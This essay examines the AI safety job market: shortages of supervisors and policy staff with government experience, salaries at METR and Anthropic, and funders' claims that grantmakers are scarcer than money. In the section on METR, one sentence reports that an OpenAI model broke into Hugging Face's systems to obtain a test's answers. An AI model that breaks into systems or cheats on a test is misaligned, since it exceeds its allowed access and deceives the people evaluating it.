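Most of the technical organisations also expected to value connectors more within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experiments. In 2024, few employers had wanted connectors. MATS said that AI companies still wanted iterators, but increasingly ones with extremely good research taste or some of a connector's skills.

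If the employers are right, the supervision problem could get worse. Suppose each senior researcher in the example above replaces two of three juniors with AI agents. The field may produce more research that year, and each senior has fewer people to supervise. But with one junior per senior, the number of seniors stops growing. Cutting junior posts saves each employer time but later leaves the whole field with fewer experienced people to hire.

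AI could also help juniors become senior faster, by letting them run many more experiments and by giving seniors more time to teach. Cutting the time this takes from five years to three would double growth in the example. But the interviewees' experience with bad code suggests that faster training won't happen automatically, since a junior who can't recognise a mistake won't learn much from it.

### What policy employers want

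In the few policy interviews that MATS held in late 2025, employers described a different shortage. They mainly lacked people who combined knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, what regulators could do or how Congress differed from the executive branch. Candidates could read about some of this, but they would have to learn other things on the job, such as when to push a proposal or how to work with someone from the other party. Employers recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks over policy projects that fellows complete on their own.

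Policy candidates also had to write for people without technical training, accept partial victories and keep going through slow procedures. Interviewees thought these social skills, which a test of research skill would not measure, separated successful candidates from others with equally strong analytical ability.

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations for 80,000 Hours and found a similar gap. They asked whom these organisations expected to hire in the coming years, how people could prepare and which qualities were hardest to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists four kinds of people who were hard to hire: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI.

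At least the last three matter directly for policy. Most jobs at the EU AI Office require European citizenship, and Mandarin is useful for work on China. A fellowship can teach European citizens about AI but can't provide citizenship, so recruiting people who already have the rarer qualification is likely to work better than training more of the usual applicants.

Respondents thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone to start making a difference. That experience could include legal work, contributing to public consultations, building relationships and a lot of reading. If they are right, the shortage should be easier to fix than a lack of research supervisors, because governments and legislatures employ many people with that much experience. To fill the shortage, some of them would have to learn about AI and accept a new job.

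BlueDot's hiring managers described a more senior person. Their ideal policy lead had worked directly with government, had a strong network and had already turned technical research into clear memos. Few people could do all that after a year. The difference may be between a first policy job and leading a policy team. If so, the worst shortage in policy would also be at the senior level.

Barnes doesn't say how many respondents named each quality, or how many of the 38 worked in policy, so "people with policy experience" could have come from 20 employers or from four. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) also lists the recommended training programmes in order of how often respondents mentioned them, without giving counts. BlueDot's courses come first, followed by the Talos fellowship, MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal. Two of the first four mainly train people for policy, so employers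 evidently value that training, but they may have named the programmes they knew best.

In an earlier set of interviews, from 2023, a small number of people at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies described what they wanted in AI governance recruits. All of them wanted people who could develop policies, which meant judging whether a measure was a good idea and working out exactly which office should carry it out and how. Few candidates could do both. Employers also lacked technical researchers who could turn a vague question, such as how well developers could train AI across scattered computers, into one that could be answered.

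In 2023, experience inside a government was very helpful but not necessary for this work. By late 2025, employers treated it as the main gap. One plausible reason is that policy organisations had moved from developing proposals to getting governments to adopt them. Interviewees in 2023 already said that chances to do this had become more frequent. But no study asked the same employers in both years, so the change could also reflect differences in who answered.

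Supervision may be less scarce in policy research than in alignment. GovAI expanded its fellowships quickly in 2025, which would have been difficult if its senior staff had no time for the fellows. Government placements are different because a congressional office or ministry has to agree to take each person.

There is very little evidence on policy employers. The 2024 MATS study left out governance organisations because it had too little information about them. The spring 2026 review of the AI safety job market, which tried to gather all the public evidence, still relied on the 2023 interviews as its fullest source on policy hiring. The reviewer had also seen newer, unpublished data suggesting a need for experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge. Even so, the reviewer was less certain about policy than about any other kind of work.

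### Generalists and people changing careers

Employers looking for chiefs of staff and operations managers disagree about whether suitable people exist. In spring 2026, after conversations with about 30 leaders across the field, the organisers of a new training programme for generalists reported that research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. They said other posts attracted hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five were qualified. The research posts included some at policy nonprofits and think tanks, so policy researchers may be plentiful even where people with government experience are scarce.

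That comparison depended heavily on the definition of "qualified", which for the non-research posts meant general competence, strong commitment to reducing AI risk and a good understanding of the field. Someone who works in operations at a think tank objected that a good programme manager could learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that management was harder to teach. One of the organisers, speaking personally, replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week and tend to get them wrong without a solid understanding of the field, which can take months to acquire.

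Two people trying to move into AI safety from other careers interviewed employers about the same question. They approached about 20 organisations and, by the time they published, had completed seven interviews and received one written answer, mostly from organisations that trained people or worked on governance. Several participants thought an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One described someone with no background in the field who had done so and greatly improved the organisation's work. But another thought research managers would struggle without some knowledge of the research. The head of a small research organisation no longer had a hiring problem because they had filled the post through a referral.

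The pair then held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. One employer had received 670 applications for one post. Another routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. But some candidates with impressive operations careers did badly in work trials, and one with a less obvious background did very well.

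Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. This caution makes sense if people need most of a year to learn the field, in which case training generalists inside the field would do more good. But if people can learn it in weeks, these employers are turning away candidates they could use.

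These interviews have an obvious bias, because the interviewers had a personal interest in finding that employers overlooked people like them, and most of the candidates got in touch after reading the interviewers' first article. The programme organisers also had a reason to find a shortage of generalists. But both groups agree that employers struggle to find the people they want, and they disagree mainly about whether the candidates or the hiring process should change.

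### Whether the needs match later hiring

A manager can say that the organisation wants ten more researchers without having the money, office space or permission to hire them. The 2023 governance interviews came with a warning that "interested in hiring" didn't mean an organisation was about to open a post. None of these studies compared employers' answers with the number of people they later interviewed, hired or rejected.

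Small samples can also miss common problems. Suppose a third of policy employers have serious trouble finding managers. If a researcher interviews five policy employers chosen at random, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them has this problem. With ten employers, the chance falls below 2 per cent. In practice the researchers didn't choose at random. MATS picked organisations using its own knowledge of the field, so it probably heard more from employers that already hire its fellows.

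Several studies may also have interviewed the same people, because the field has few senior staff, and this overlap is hard to check because most of the interviews were anonymous. The spring 2026 review relied heavily on MATS and on a few grantmakers who publish a lot, so its agreement with MATS is weak evidence that MATS was right.

MATS also trains junior researchers, and both of its reports asked readers for donations. Its recommendation that mentors write standard assessments of fellows would make a MATS fellowship more valuable. Its main finding, that employers have more juniors than they can supervise, is more credible because a programme that trains juniors gains little by reporting it. Barnes was encouraging a newsletter's more than 500,000 subscribers to apply for jobs, so the reassurance that people don't need ten years' experience deserves more caution.

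Nobody has checked the 2024 findings against later hiring. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally assessed them, but thought the three types still held up and the emphasis was shifting. It suggested looking again in two years. In 2024, interviewees at AI companies wanted experienced iterators, and those at groups of 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers first. Checking these preferences against hiring wouldn't be difficult, because MATS still knows whom it interviewed and could ask each employer whom it has hired since, which posts it left empty and which it never opened.

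## What salaries show

Pay seems to be stronger evidence of a shortage than what hiring managers say, because raising a salary costs an employer money. Experienced alignment researchers can earn about twice as much as experienced policy staff, but that gap depends at least as much on the employer as on the field, and most fellowships pay beginners in the two fields almost the same. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that alignment needs people more.

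### Pay at each level

MATS pays every fellow in its autumn 2026 round $5,000 a month, whether they work on alignment or governance, and covers housing, meals and travel. IAPS pays its policy fellows $15,000 for three months, the same monthly rate. GovAI's 2026 summer fellowship in London pays fellows on its non-research track £12,000 for three months, or a little over $5,000 a month.

AI companies pay junior researchers far more than MATS does. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) advertised $15,400 a month for its AI safety fellowship, three times the MATS stipend, though the real difference is smaller because MATS also provides free housing and Anthropic doesn't. A shortage of applicants is very unlikely to explain Anthropic's pay, since by one estimate it had about 60 applicants per place.

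The two fields pay experienced staff differently. Horizon pays $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, for its full-time policy placements in Washington. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed base salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff. The $190,000 in Horizon's advert is about two-thirds of METR's minimum. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, which suggests that permanent safety staff at those companies earn similar base pay.

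Anthropic pays similar rates on two fixed-term programmes for experienced people. Its residency for established technical leaders pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Its October 2026 advert for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers $300,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata, to people with doctorates in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law.

| Post | Field | Year | Pay as advertised | Yearly rate |
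|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | Both | 2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $60,000 |
| IAPS fellow | Policy | 2026 | $15,000 for three months | $60,000 |
| IAPS senior fellow | Policy | 2026 | $22,000 for three months | $88,000 |
| GovAI summer fellow | Policy | 2026 | £12,000 for three months | £48,000 |
| Anthropic AI safety fellow | Alignment | 2026 | $15,400 a month | $184,800 |
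| EU AI Office technical staff | Both | 2025 | Yearly salary, lightly taxed | about $55,000–$120,000 |
| Horizon fellow | Policy | 2027 | Yearly salary | $78,000–$190,000+ |
| METR technical staff | Alignment | 2026 | Yearly base salary | $285,548–$503,116 |
| Anthropic conceptual reasoning fellow | Policy, law, philosophy and others | 2026 | $100,000–$167,000 for four months | $300,000–$500,000 |
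| Anthropic resident | Alignment | 2026 | Yearly equivalent, for six weeks to six months | $350,000–$500,000 |

These figures are all cash pay and exclude equity (shares in the employer). Nonprofits and governments have no shares to offer, but permanent staff at AI companies often receive them, so the table understates what an experienced alignment researcher could earn by choosing a company over METR.

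The yearly rates for short programmes can also mislead. A MATS fellow receives the stipend for ten weeks and may then spend months looking for the next position, so few people will earn $60,000 in a year from fellowships.

### METR's search for staff

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August 2026 that the organisation could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough people. This comes from a Chinese account of the article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), whose title roughly means "Even $500,000 a year can't attract anyone, and AI safety is short of talent".

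Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, which had 35 staff by the time of the article. Ideally, she would make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage of people already limited how many questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

Much of the extra work came from outside requests. According to 金融界, governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help understanding or testing AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to help investigate.

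The Chinese title overstates the problem, since 35 people had accepted METR's terms and $503,000 is the top of a range that starts at $285,548. But METR's case is stronger than most employers' complaints. Low base pay is unlikely to explain the problem, and METR was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more than the advertised maximum. Nationality is also less of an obstacle for METR than for governments, because METR can usually sponsor American work visas outside the annual lottery.

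The remaining explanations are METR's hiring bar, the lack of equity and a real scarcity of suitable people. According to METR's *Careers*, most candidates go through some combination of a coding test, take-home work tests, interviews and a trial of about two days. Barnes's remarks don't show which of the three explanations matters most. METR could help settle this by publishing how many people it rejected and how many refused its offers.

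METR's president, Chris Painter, hinted that what METR offers affects who joins. He said METR's pay was close to the AI companies' but came without equity, and that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation. If an AI company offers the same base salary plus $200,000 a year in shares, someone who chooses METR gives up the shares. METR doesn't take money from leading AI companies or their employees, so it can't ask the companies to make up the difference.

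Raising pay to attract more people also means paying existing staff more. Suppose METR could attract five more people by raising its offer from $400,000 to $500,000, but had to give its 35 existing staff the same $100,000 raise for fairness. The new salaries would cost $2.5 million a year and the raises $3.5 million, so each additional person would cost $1.2 million a year. Barnes may be right that METR can fund every suitable person who would join at today's pay, even if donors would hesitate to pay $1.2 million for the next one. Whether METR then has a talent constraint depends on what else $1.2 million could buy.

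A higher salary at METR could fill a vacancy there but open one elsewhere in the field, because some of the people METR hires leave jobs at other organizations working on AI. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote METR's risk report of May 2026, previously worked on AI at Coefficient Giving, which can't find enough grantmakers.

New laws could greatly increase demand for this kind of work. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly audit of AI companies' compliance and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. She reports that too few skilled people are available to staff such a system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people could answer the technical questions and the related questions about companies' internal governance. The shortage she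 describes therefore covers both AI alignment and AI policy.

Painter was more optimistic and thought the field could expand very quickly once there were clear rules or industry standards. Both views could be right at different times, because a law would create the need for auditors immediately, but recruits would take a while to train. If so, METR's shortage of technical staff depends partly on what policy people achieve.

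### Why high technical pay need not mean greater neglect

People who can do alignment research can usually also build AI systems, and the companies that want them to do so are rich. An alignment employer has to offer enough to compete, whether it has one vacancy or a hundred. In simplified form, a person accepts a job if

pay + value placed on the work ≥ best outside offer

where the second term is how much income the person would give up to do this work instead. The lowest salary an employer can pay is therefore the outside offer minus that amount.

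For example, an engineer who could earn $450,000 at an AI company and would give up $100,000 a year to work on alignment will accept $350,000. A policy researcher who could earn $130,000 at a consultancy and would give up $40,000 will accept $90,000. The engineer would cost nearly four times as much, but neither salary depends on how many posts are empty or how much useful work nobody is doing.

Anthropic sought professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a rank above senior engineer) for its residency, and didn't require a background in machine learning. Applications closed on 22 November 2026. People this senior already have good jobs, so a stipend of $5,000 a month would attract few of them. The residency's rates work out to about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks and $175,000 to $250,000 for six months. Anthropic (2026) advertised the British version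 at £265,000 to £375,000 a year, which is close to the same rate.

But the residency is also evidence that senior alignment researchers are scarce. Anthropic said that AI research increasingly depends on setting a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have these skills already. Alignment employers had told MATS that they lacked people with this kind of judgement. Anthropic was willing to hire for it and teach residents machine learning afterwards, with a mentor for each. It would have less reason to pay physicists $350,000 a year while retraining them if it already had plenty of senior alignment researchers.

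Outside offers don't fully explain METR's pay either. Ai2's October 2026 advert, *Senior Research Engineer, Olmo + Molmo*, offers $174,240 to $261,360 plus a bonus. Ai2 is a Seattle nonprofit that trains its own AI models, so its engineers could presumably also work for an AI company. Yet the top of its base range is below the bottom of METR's. Seattle is cheaper than Berkeley, the bonus may be large, and METR may be looking for more senior people. Some engineers may also accept less because they value building openly available models. Still, METR apparently either has to pay more than another nonprofit that needs similar skills or has chosen to.

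A salary sets a minimum on how much the employer values the work. METR wouldn't pay someone $400,000 for research it thought was worth $100,000, so high pay is some evidence that its donors and managers consider the work important. But a low salary doesn't set a maximum, because a think tank could pay $90,000 whether it values the researcher's work at $100,000 or $1 million, as long as a good candidate accepts that salary.

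Lower salaries also let a donor fund more staff. With $3.6 million a year for salaries, a donor can employ nine alignment researchers at $400,000 or 40 policy researchers at $90,000. If there are suitable people for both sets of posts, an alignment researcher would have to achieve more than four times as much as a policy researcher for the alignment posts to be the better use of the money.

### Why low policy pay need not mean plenty of people

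Government pay scales are the simplest reason policy salaries can stay low during a shortage. In its advert for a technical role, the UK AI Security Institute offered a special allowance that more than doubled the ordinary civil service salary, so the official scale was a poor guide to how scarce qualified people were. A policy official paid on the same scale without an allowance may be just as hard to replace.

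Donors' expectations can have a similar effect. A donor who judges a think tank's budget by what other think tanks pay will approve $110,000 for a policy researcher and question $250,000, even if the post has been empty for a year. The same donor may accept $400,000 for an engineer because AI companies' salaries are well known. The difference in pay then comes from which employers the donor uses for comparison.

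Many people also accept lower pay for work they value, a difference economists call a compensating differential. A policy organisation can therefore pay $90,000 to a committed researcher who could earn $130,000 elsewhere. The work may also attract so many young applicants that the organisation sees no reason to pay more.

The people AI policy most needs may not accept the same discount. Someone with ten years in a legislature may earn $250,000 as a lobbyist and have a mortgage and two children. If that person would give up $60,000 a year to work on AI policy, an employer would have to offer $190,000. A think tank that pays $110,000 could receive 300 applications and still find nobody with the experience it wants. Horizon's wide pay range helps with this problem because it lets one programme hire both new graduates and experienced professionals.

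Policy researchers' outside offers may also be improving. The Anthropic fellowship for people in law, policy and related subjects lasts four months and pays $100,000 to $167,000, so a fellow can earn more in that time than many Horizon fellows earn in a year. Unlike think tank staff, fellows test how well Anthropic's models reason about their field and build training tasks for them, and they need practical experience with its software. A few such places will hardly affect think tanks, but if AI companies hired hundreds of these people permanently, think tanks would have to pay more or lose staff. Policy salaries would then rise even if governments needed no more advice.

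Anthropic also pays well for work outside research. In October 2026 it advertised $295,000 to $345,000 for a writer of executive communications with at least eight years' experience, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026). Few people would take that salary as evidence of a severe shortage of corporate speechwriters. Anthropic's salaries for alignment research are likewise high partly because it is a rich company in San Francisco.

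### Levels and changes over time

Changes in pay are more informative than pay levels if each field is compared with the jobs its workers would otherwise take. The following figures are invented.

| Occupation | First year | Second year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | $400,000 | $420,000 | 5% |
| Engineer building AI systems | $450,000 | $495,000 | 10% |
| AI policy researcher | $100,000 | $115,000 | 15% |
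| Researcher in other technology policy | $105,000 | $108,000 | 3% |

In the second year alignment researchers still earn more than three and a half times as much as AI policy researchers. But the change in each field's pay relative to its nearest alternative is

(1 + rise in the field) ÷ (1 + rise in the outside occupation) − 1

which gives 1.05 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or a fall of about 5 per cent, for alignment, and 1.15 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or a rise of about 12 per cent, for policy. Employers have had to compete harder for policy researchers over the year, so by this measure the shortage is growing in policy, although alignment has the higher salaries in both years. Dividing by outside pay also removes the part of the rise that comes from AI companies' demand for engineers in general.

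The fall in alignment pay is harder to interpret. Alignment employers may have had enough people and seen no need to match the companies' raises. Or donors may have refused to fund matching raises, in which case researchers will be leaving for the companies and the shortage will be getting worse as relative pay falls. A count of vacancies and resignations would show which explanation is right.

METR advertised a salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for someone to lead a research stream in December 2025, and the same range for a research post in March 2026. By June the range for technical staff was $285,548 to $503,116, which was 14 per cent higher at the bottom and 12 per cent higher at the top. The range in METR's advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was still about the same in August.

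The adverts are for different jobs, so the apparent rapid rise is not a like-for-like comparison. A copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* online in May gives a range of only $257,795 to $340,934. Measured from that copy, the maximum rose by 48 per cent in about a month, which is hard to believe as a change in pay for the same work. METR had merged several research roles into one advert and later concentrated on hiring people to run its evaluations, so the range may have changed because the mix of seniority changed. The copy may also be wrong.

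Even a reliable series of METR salaries would need to be compared with pay at AI companies. If base salaries for similar engineers there rose by 5 per cent between March and June, METR's offers became more competitive, but if they rose by 20 per cent, METR fell behind despite its own increase. Salaries for the same job at the same level, from both kinds of employer and over several years, would show which field's employers are under more pressure. For policy, the same data would be needed from think tanks and from the law firms, consultancies or government departments that their staff would otherwise join.

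An employer could also test whether higher pay attracts more good candidates by raising a salary and comparing how many applicants pass its work tests before and after. If a 20 per cent raise increases the number from 10 to 20, low pay was evidently keeping suitable people away. If the number rises only to 11, there may be few other people with the skills, or those who have them may care about something other than salary. The employer would also have to check where the new candidates came from, because recruiting from other alignment groups doesn't increase the total number of alignment researchers.

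Barnes reported a shortage in August, about two months after METR's higher range appeared. It was too soon to conclude that the increase had failed, since people need time to hear about a job, pass the tests and leave their current job. Testing a pay rise would be cheaper in policy, where a 20 per cent rise on a $100,000 salary costs $20,000 per person, compared with $80,000 on a $400,000 salary.

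## Funders who say people, not money, are scarce

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He said most of that money was held up because very few advisers could find and check projects. Later that year, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grants wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". The post also claims that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

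The two claims need different evidence because the first is about a funder's own employees and the second is about anyone who might enter alignment or policy. Funders have offered much more support for the first.

### How much money there is, and for which field

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. It describes this as funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training programmes.

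Policy isn't on that list, and the totals may or may not include it. Muehlhauser's forecast in May, also about $1 billion, was for AI grantmaking in general. Coefficient Giving mentions a grant of $68 million over three years to the data organisation Epoch AI alongside its totals. That grant came from Muehlhauser and a colleague on his team, which handles governance and policy. This suggests the totals cover at least some of the policy team's grants, but there is no published figure for policy alone.

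Technical safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger. If those grants are part of the larger totals, technical research rose from 27 to 45 per cent of the money, while the rest grew by 59 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million.

Money committed in one year can also be spent over several. The Epoch AI grant comes to about $23 million a year, and Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. A billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore pay some salaries in 2027 and 2028.

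Other funders are growing quickly too. An August 2026 digest of AI safety funders gives rough figures for them, many of which are best guesses. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit. The investor Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences. Manifund is an open platform where independent regrantors choose projects.

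| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety | 2026 money per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 70 | $14M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 | $27M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 | $125M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 8 | $13M |
| SFF | $35M | $30M | 8 | $4M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | $10M |
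| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 1 | $6M |

These seven funders expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times their 2025 total. The sum is a little too high because some of them give through one another. It's also uncertain because the Longview figure is the first half of the year doubled, and the OpenAI Foundation's money also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. None of the totals separates alignment from policy, so we can't tell from them which field has more money relative to the work available.

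### A few dozen people who assess the grants

Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had just left Coefficient Giving's governance and policy team after two and a half years and was about to join another funder. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Counting programme leaders, advisers and people in similar positions raised the estimate to between 70 and 90, which is roughly consistent with the staff numbers in the August digest.

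If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Hazell argued that this is too much for them to handle well. He regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals turned down or left waiting, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. He also thought more grantmakers would attract more money, because donors give more readily when somebody they trust can find and check the projects.

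According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, several other major funders say the same, and the field needs dozens more grantmakers. The piece discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer, so it adds only a little support to Hazell's account.

The clearest public sign of the problem comes from policy. Coefficient Giving had an open call for AI governance proposals, including research, training programmes and general support for existing organisations. Its *Request for Proposals* warned from the start that the funder might have to pause the call if it lacked staff to evaluate the proposals. The funder closed the call on 25 January 2026 to give its staff more time to look for gaps in the field and fill them.

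Coefficient Giving expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, but closing the call changed who was likely to get the money. Before the call closed, a policy researcher whom no grantmaker knew could send in a one-hour expression of interest and expect an answer within about three weeks. Afterwards, that researcher depended more on a grantmaker finding them. A year earlier, by contrast, an open call for technical research had helped Coefficient Giving make more than 200 technical grants in 2025.

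The number of grantmakers a funder needs depends heavily on how it works. By the August digest's figures, the OpenAI Foundation expected to give nine times as much per staff member as Coefficient Giving. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with one staff member, while 226 were listed for Coefficient Giving, which had a staff of 70. The comparison is partly unfair because Manifund's regrantors, who aren't on its staff, do much of the choosing. Still, a funder can move money with few employees if it accepts outside judgement or makes larger grants.

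Coefficient Giving moved in that direction during 2026. In March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because grantmakers would be busy helping to create organisations that could use more money later. By autumn, it expected its AI giving to nearly triple. It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also provided an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

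So grantmakers' time was not a fixed limit. But the quicker method may help alignment more than policy, because a large research group with a computing budget can use $50 million from one grant and most policy groups can't. The four large grants that the funder singled out all went to research or data organisations: Tsimerman's institute, Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI.

Higher pay might also ease the shortage. Berger wrote that some people Coefficient Giving tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. The funder won't match that, but was considering making its pay more competitive. If a new grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise sit idle for a year, a $1 million salary would equal about 3 per cent of that sum. A funder might still hesitate, because it would have to raise other salaries too and can't buy good judgement just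 by paying more. Another cause of the shortage, according to Hazell, was that Coefficient Giving had probably made the mistake of hiring too slowly.

### The scarcest link sets the output

A donated dollar has to pass through several hands before it pays for any research. A grantmaker has to approve a project, a founder has to run it, experienced people have to supervise the work, and enough suitable staff have to do it. If every link is necessary, then

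funded posts = the smallest number that any one link can support

The following numbers are invented.

| Link | Supply | Posts it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $900 million, at $300,000 per post | 3,000 |
| Grantmakers | 20, each handling $15 million | 1,000 |
| Founders | 50 organisations, with room for 25 posts each | 1,250 |
| Supervisors | 350, each filling one post and guiding three juniors | 1,400 |
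| Staff | 2,000 suitable people, including the supervisors | 2,000 |

This field has 1,000 filled posts and $600 million unspent. It would ordinarily be described as short of people, yet 1,000 suitable people have no post. Training another 500 juniors would only add to that number. Five more grantmakers would raise the number of posts to 1,250, but a sixth alone would add none because there would be too few organisations to fund. Six more organisations and three more grantmakers beyond those five would raise the total to 1,400 posts, where supervision becomes the limit.

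In that example, eight grantmakers and six founders increase the field's output by 40 per cent. A funder in this position who says that talent is scarce is right about grantmakers and founders, but a new graduate who takes this as a reason to apply for a fellowship has misunderstood it.

The links also affect one another. If grantmakers handle $18.75 million each instead of $15 million, the same 20 people can support 1,250 posts. Coefficient Giving did roughly this when it made larger grants and shortened its investigations. Grantmakers also create other links. Hazell encouraged IAPS to start a fellowship and recommended a grant for it. IAPS had already considered one, but his advice and the money persuaded it to go ahead. The fellowship now has more than 190 applicants per place, so his suggestion did more to increase the supply of policy places than several thousand extra applicants could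 have.

Founders may be as scarce as grantmakers. According to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they'd like to see, including policy work in many neglected countries. Grantmakers have to recruit these founders, so the shortage of grantmakers makes the shortage of founders worse.

Alignment and policy share some grantmakers but have separate founders, supervisors and staff, so the kind of person each lacks most can differ. Alignment employers have reported a lack of supervisors, and policy employers a lack of people with government experience. A funder's statement that "the field" is short of people doesn't distinguish between these shortages.

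### Earlier versions of the claim

Funders and employers said much the same when there was far less money. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Surveys in 2017 and 2018 asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire. They often gave figures of hundreds of thousands of dollars for junior staff and millions for senior staff, many times what these people earned. Many readers took this as proof that the movement needed people much more than donations.

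Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly didn't hire faster or pay more. The survey question was also about someone the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. Suppose an organisation would give up $400,000 to keep an employee who earns $80,000. Part of that sum may be the cost of a long search and months of lost work, and part may reflect how exceptional the employee is. The next applicant wouldn't spare the organisation those costs or be as exceptional. If the runner-up would have done the job almost as well, one more applicant of the same quality might be worth only a few thousand dollars to the organisation, even though it answered the survey honestly.

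The surveys are weak evidence about alignment or policy today because they covered organisations working on many causes. They also caused confusion that is still common. Muehlhauser's claim avoids part of this confusion because it is about the next grantmaker, whom Coefficient Giving often fails to hire, rather than the value of its current grantmakers.

Peter Favaloro, a technical safety grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical grants over the previous year or two. But when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. Hiring more grantmakers would therefore have helped less than their workload suggested, at least until someone proposed more projects.

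According to Berger's letter, technical research at first lacked both talented people and a clear idea of what to do. By early 2025, as better AI models made experiments easier, a lack of useful research directions was no longer the main limit, and the field was short of both funding and talent. What the field lacks can evidently change within a year or two, so any claim about it needs a date.

### Good organisations that still want money

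The blogger Scott Alexander, who had objected to Coefficient Giving's appeal for grantmakers, also doubted that money had to go unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The $50 million total would be about 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work that year.

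Alexander also pointed to the SFF, which sometimes hires people, including him, as temporary grantmakers. They spend a month or two looking into organisations and then direct millions of dollars to the ones that seem good and underfunded. He argued that Coefficient Giving could use this method too if it works, and that the SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser, speaking for Coefficient Giving, declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good group might still have a funding gap.

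| Reason for the gap | What would close it |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider range of donors, and other donors' money is scarcer | Money from someone else |
| More spending would do some good, but less than the funder's other options | A lower standard, or a better plan |
| The group has found new uses for money since its last grant, and the funder can't recheck every group every few months | Grantmakers' time |
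| The group is waiting for a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

Only the last two support the claim that people are scarcer than money. The first is a shortage of money from particular sources. The second means Coefficient Giving expects to find better uses for its money than these grants, now or later, so it isn't treating its funds as unlimited. It also said later in the year that it would keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

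He answered that the SFF's temporary grantmakers mostly respond to applications, which takes little time, whereas most of Coefficient Giving's new staff would work out what was missing and recruit someone to build it. The distinction is reasonable, but it supports Alexander's point about existing organisations. If several of them could use money, and part-time reviewers could check them in a month or two, a funder could support them without hiring senior strategists. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant, which would take little effort and save others from repeating the work.

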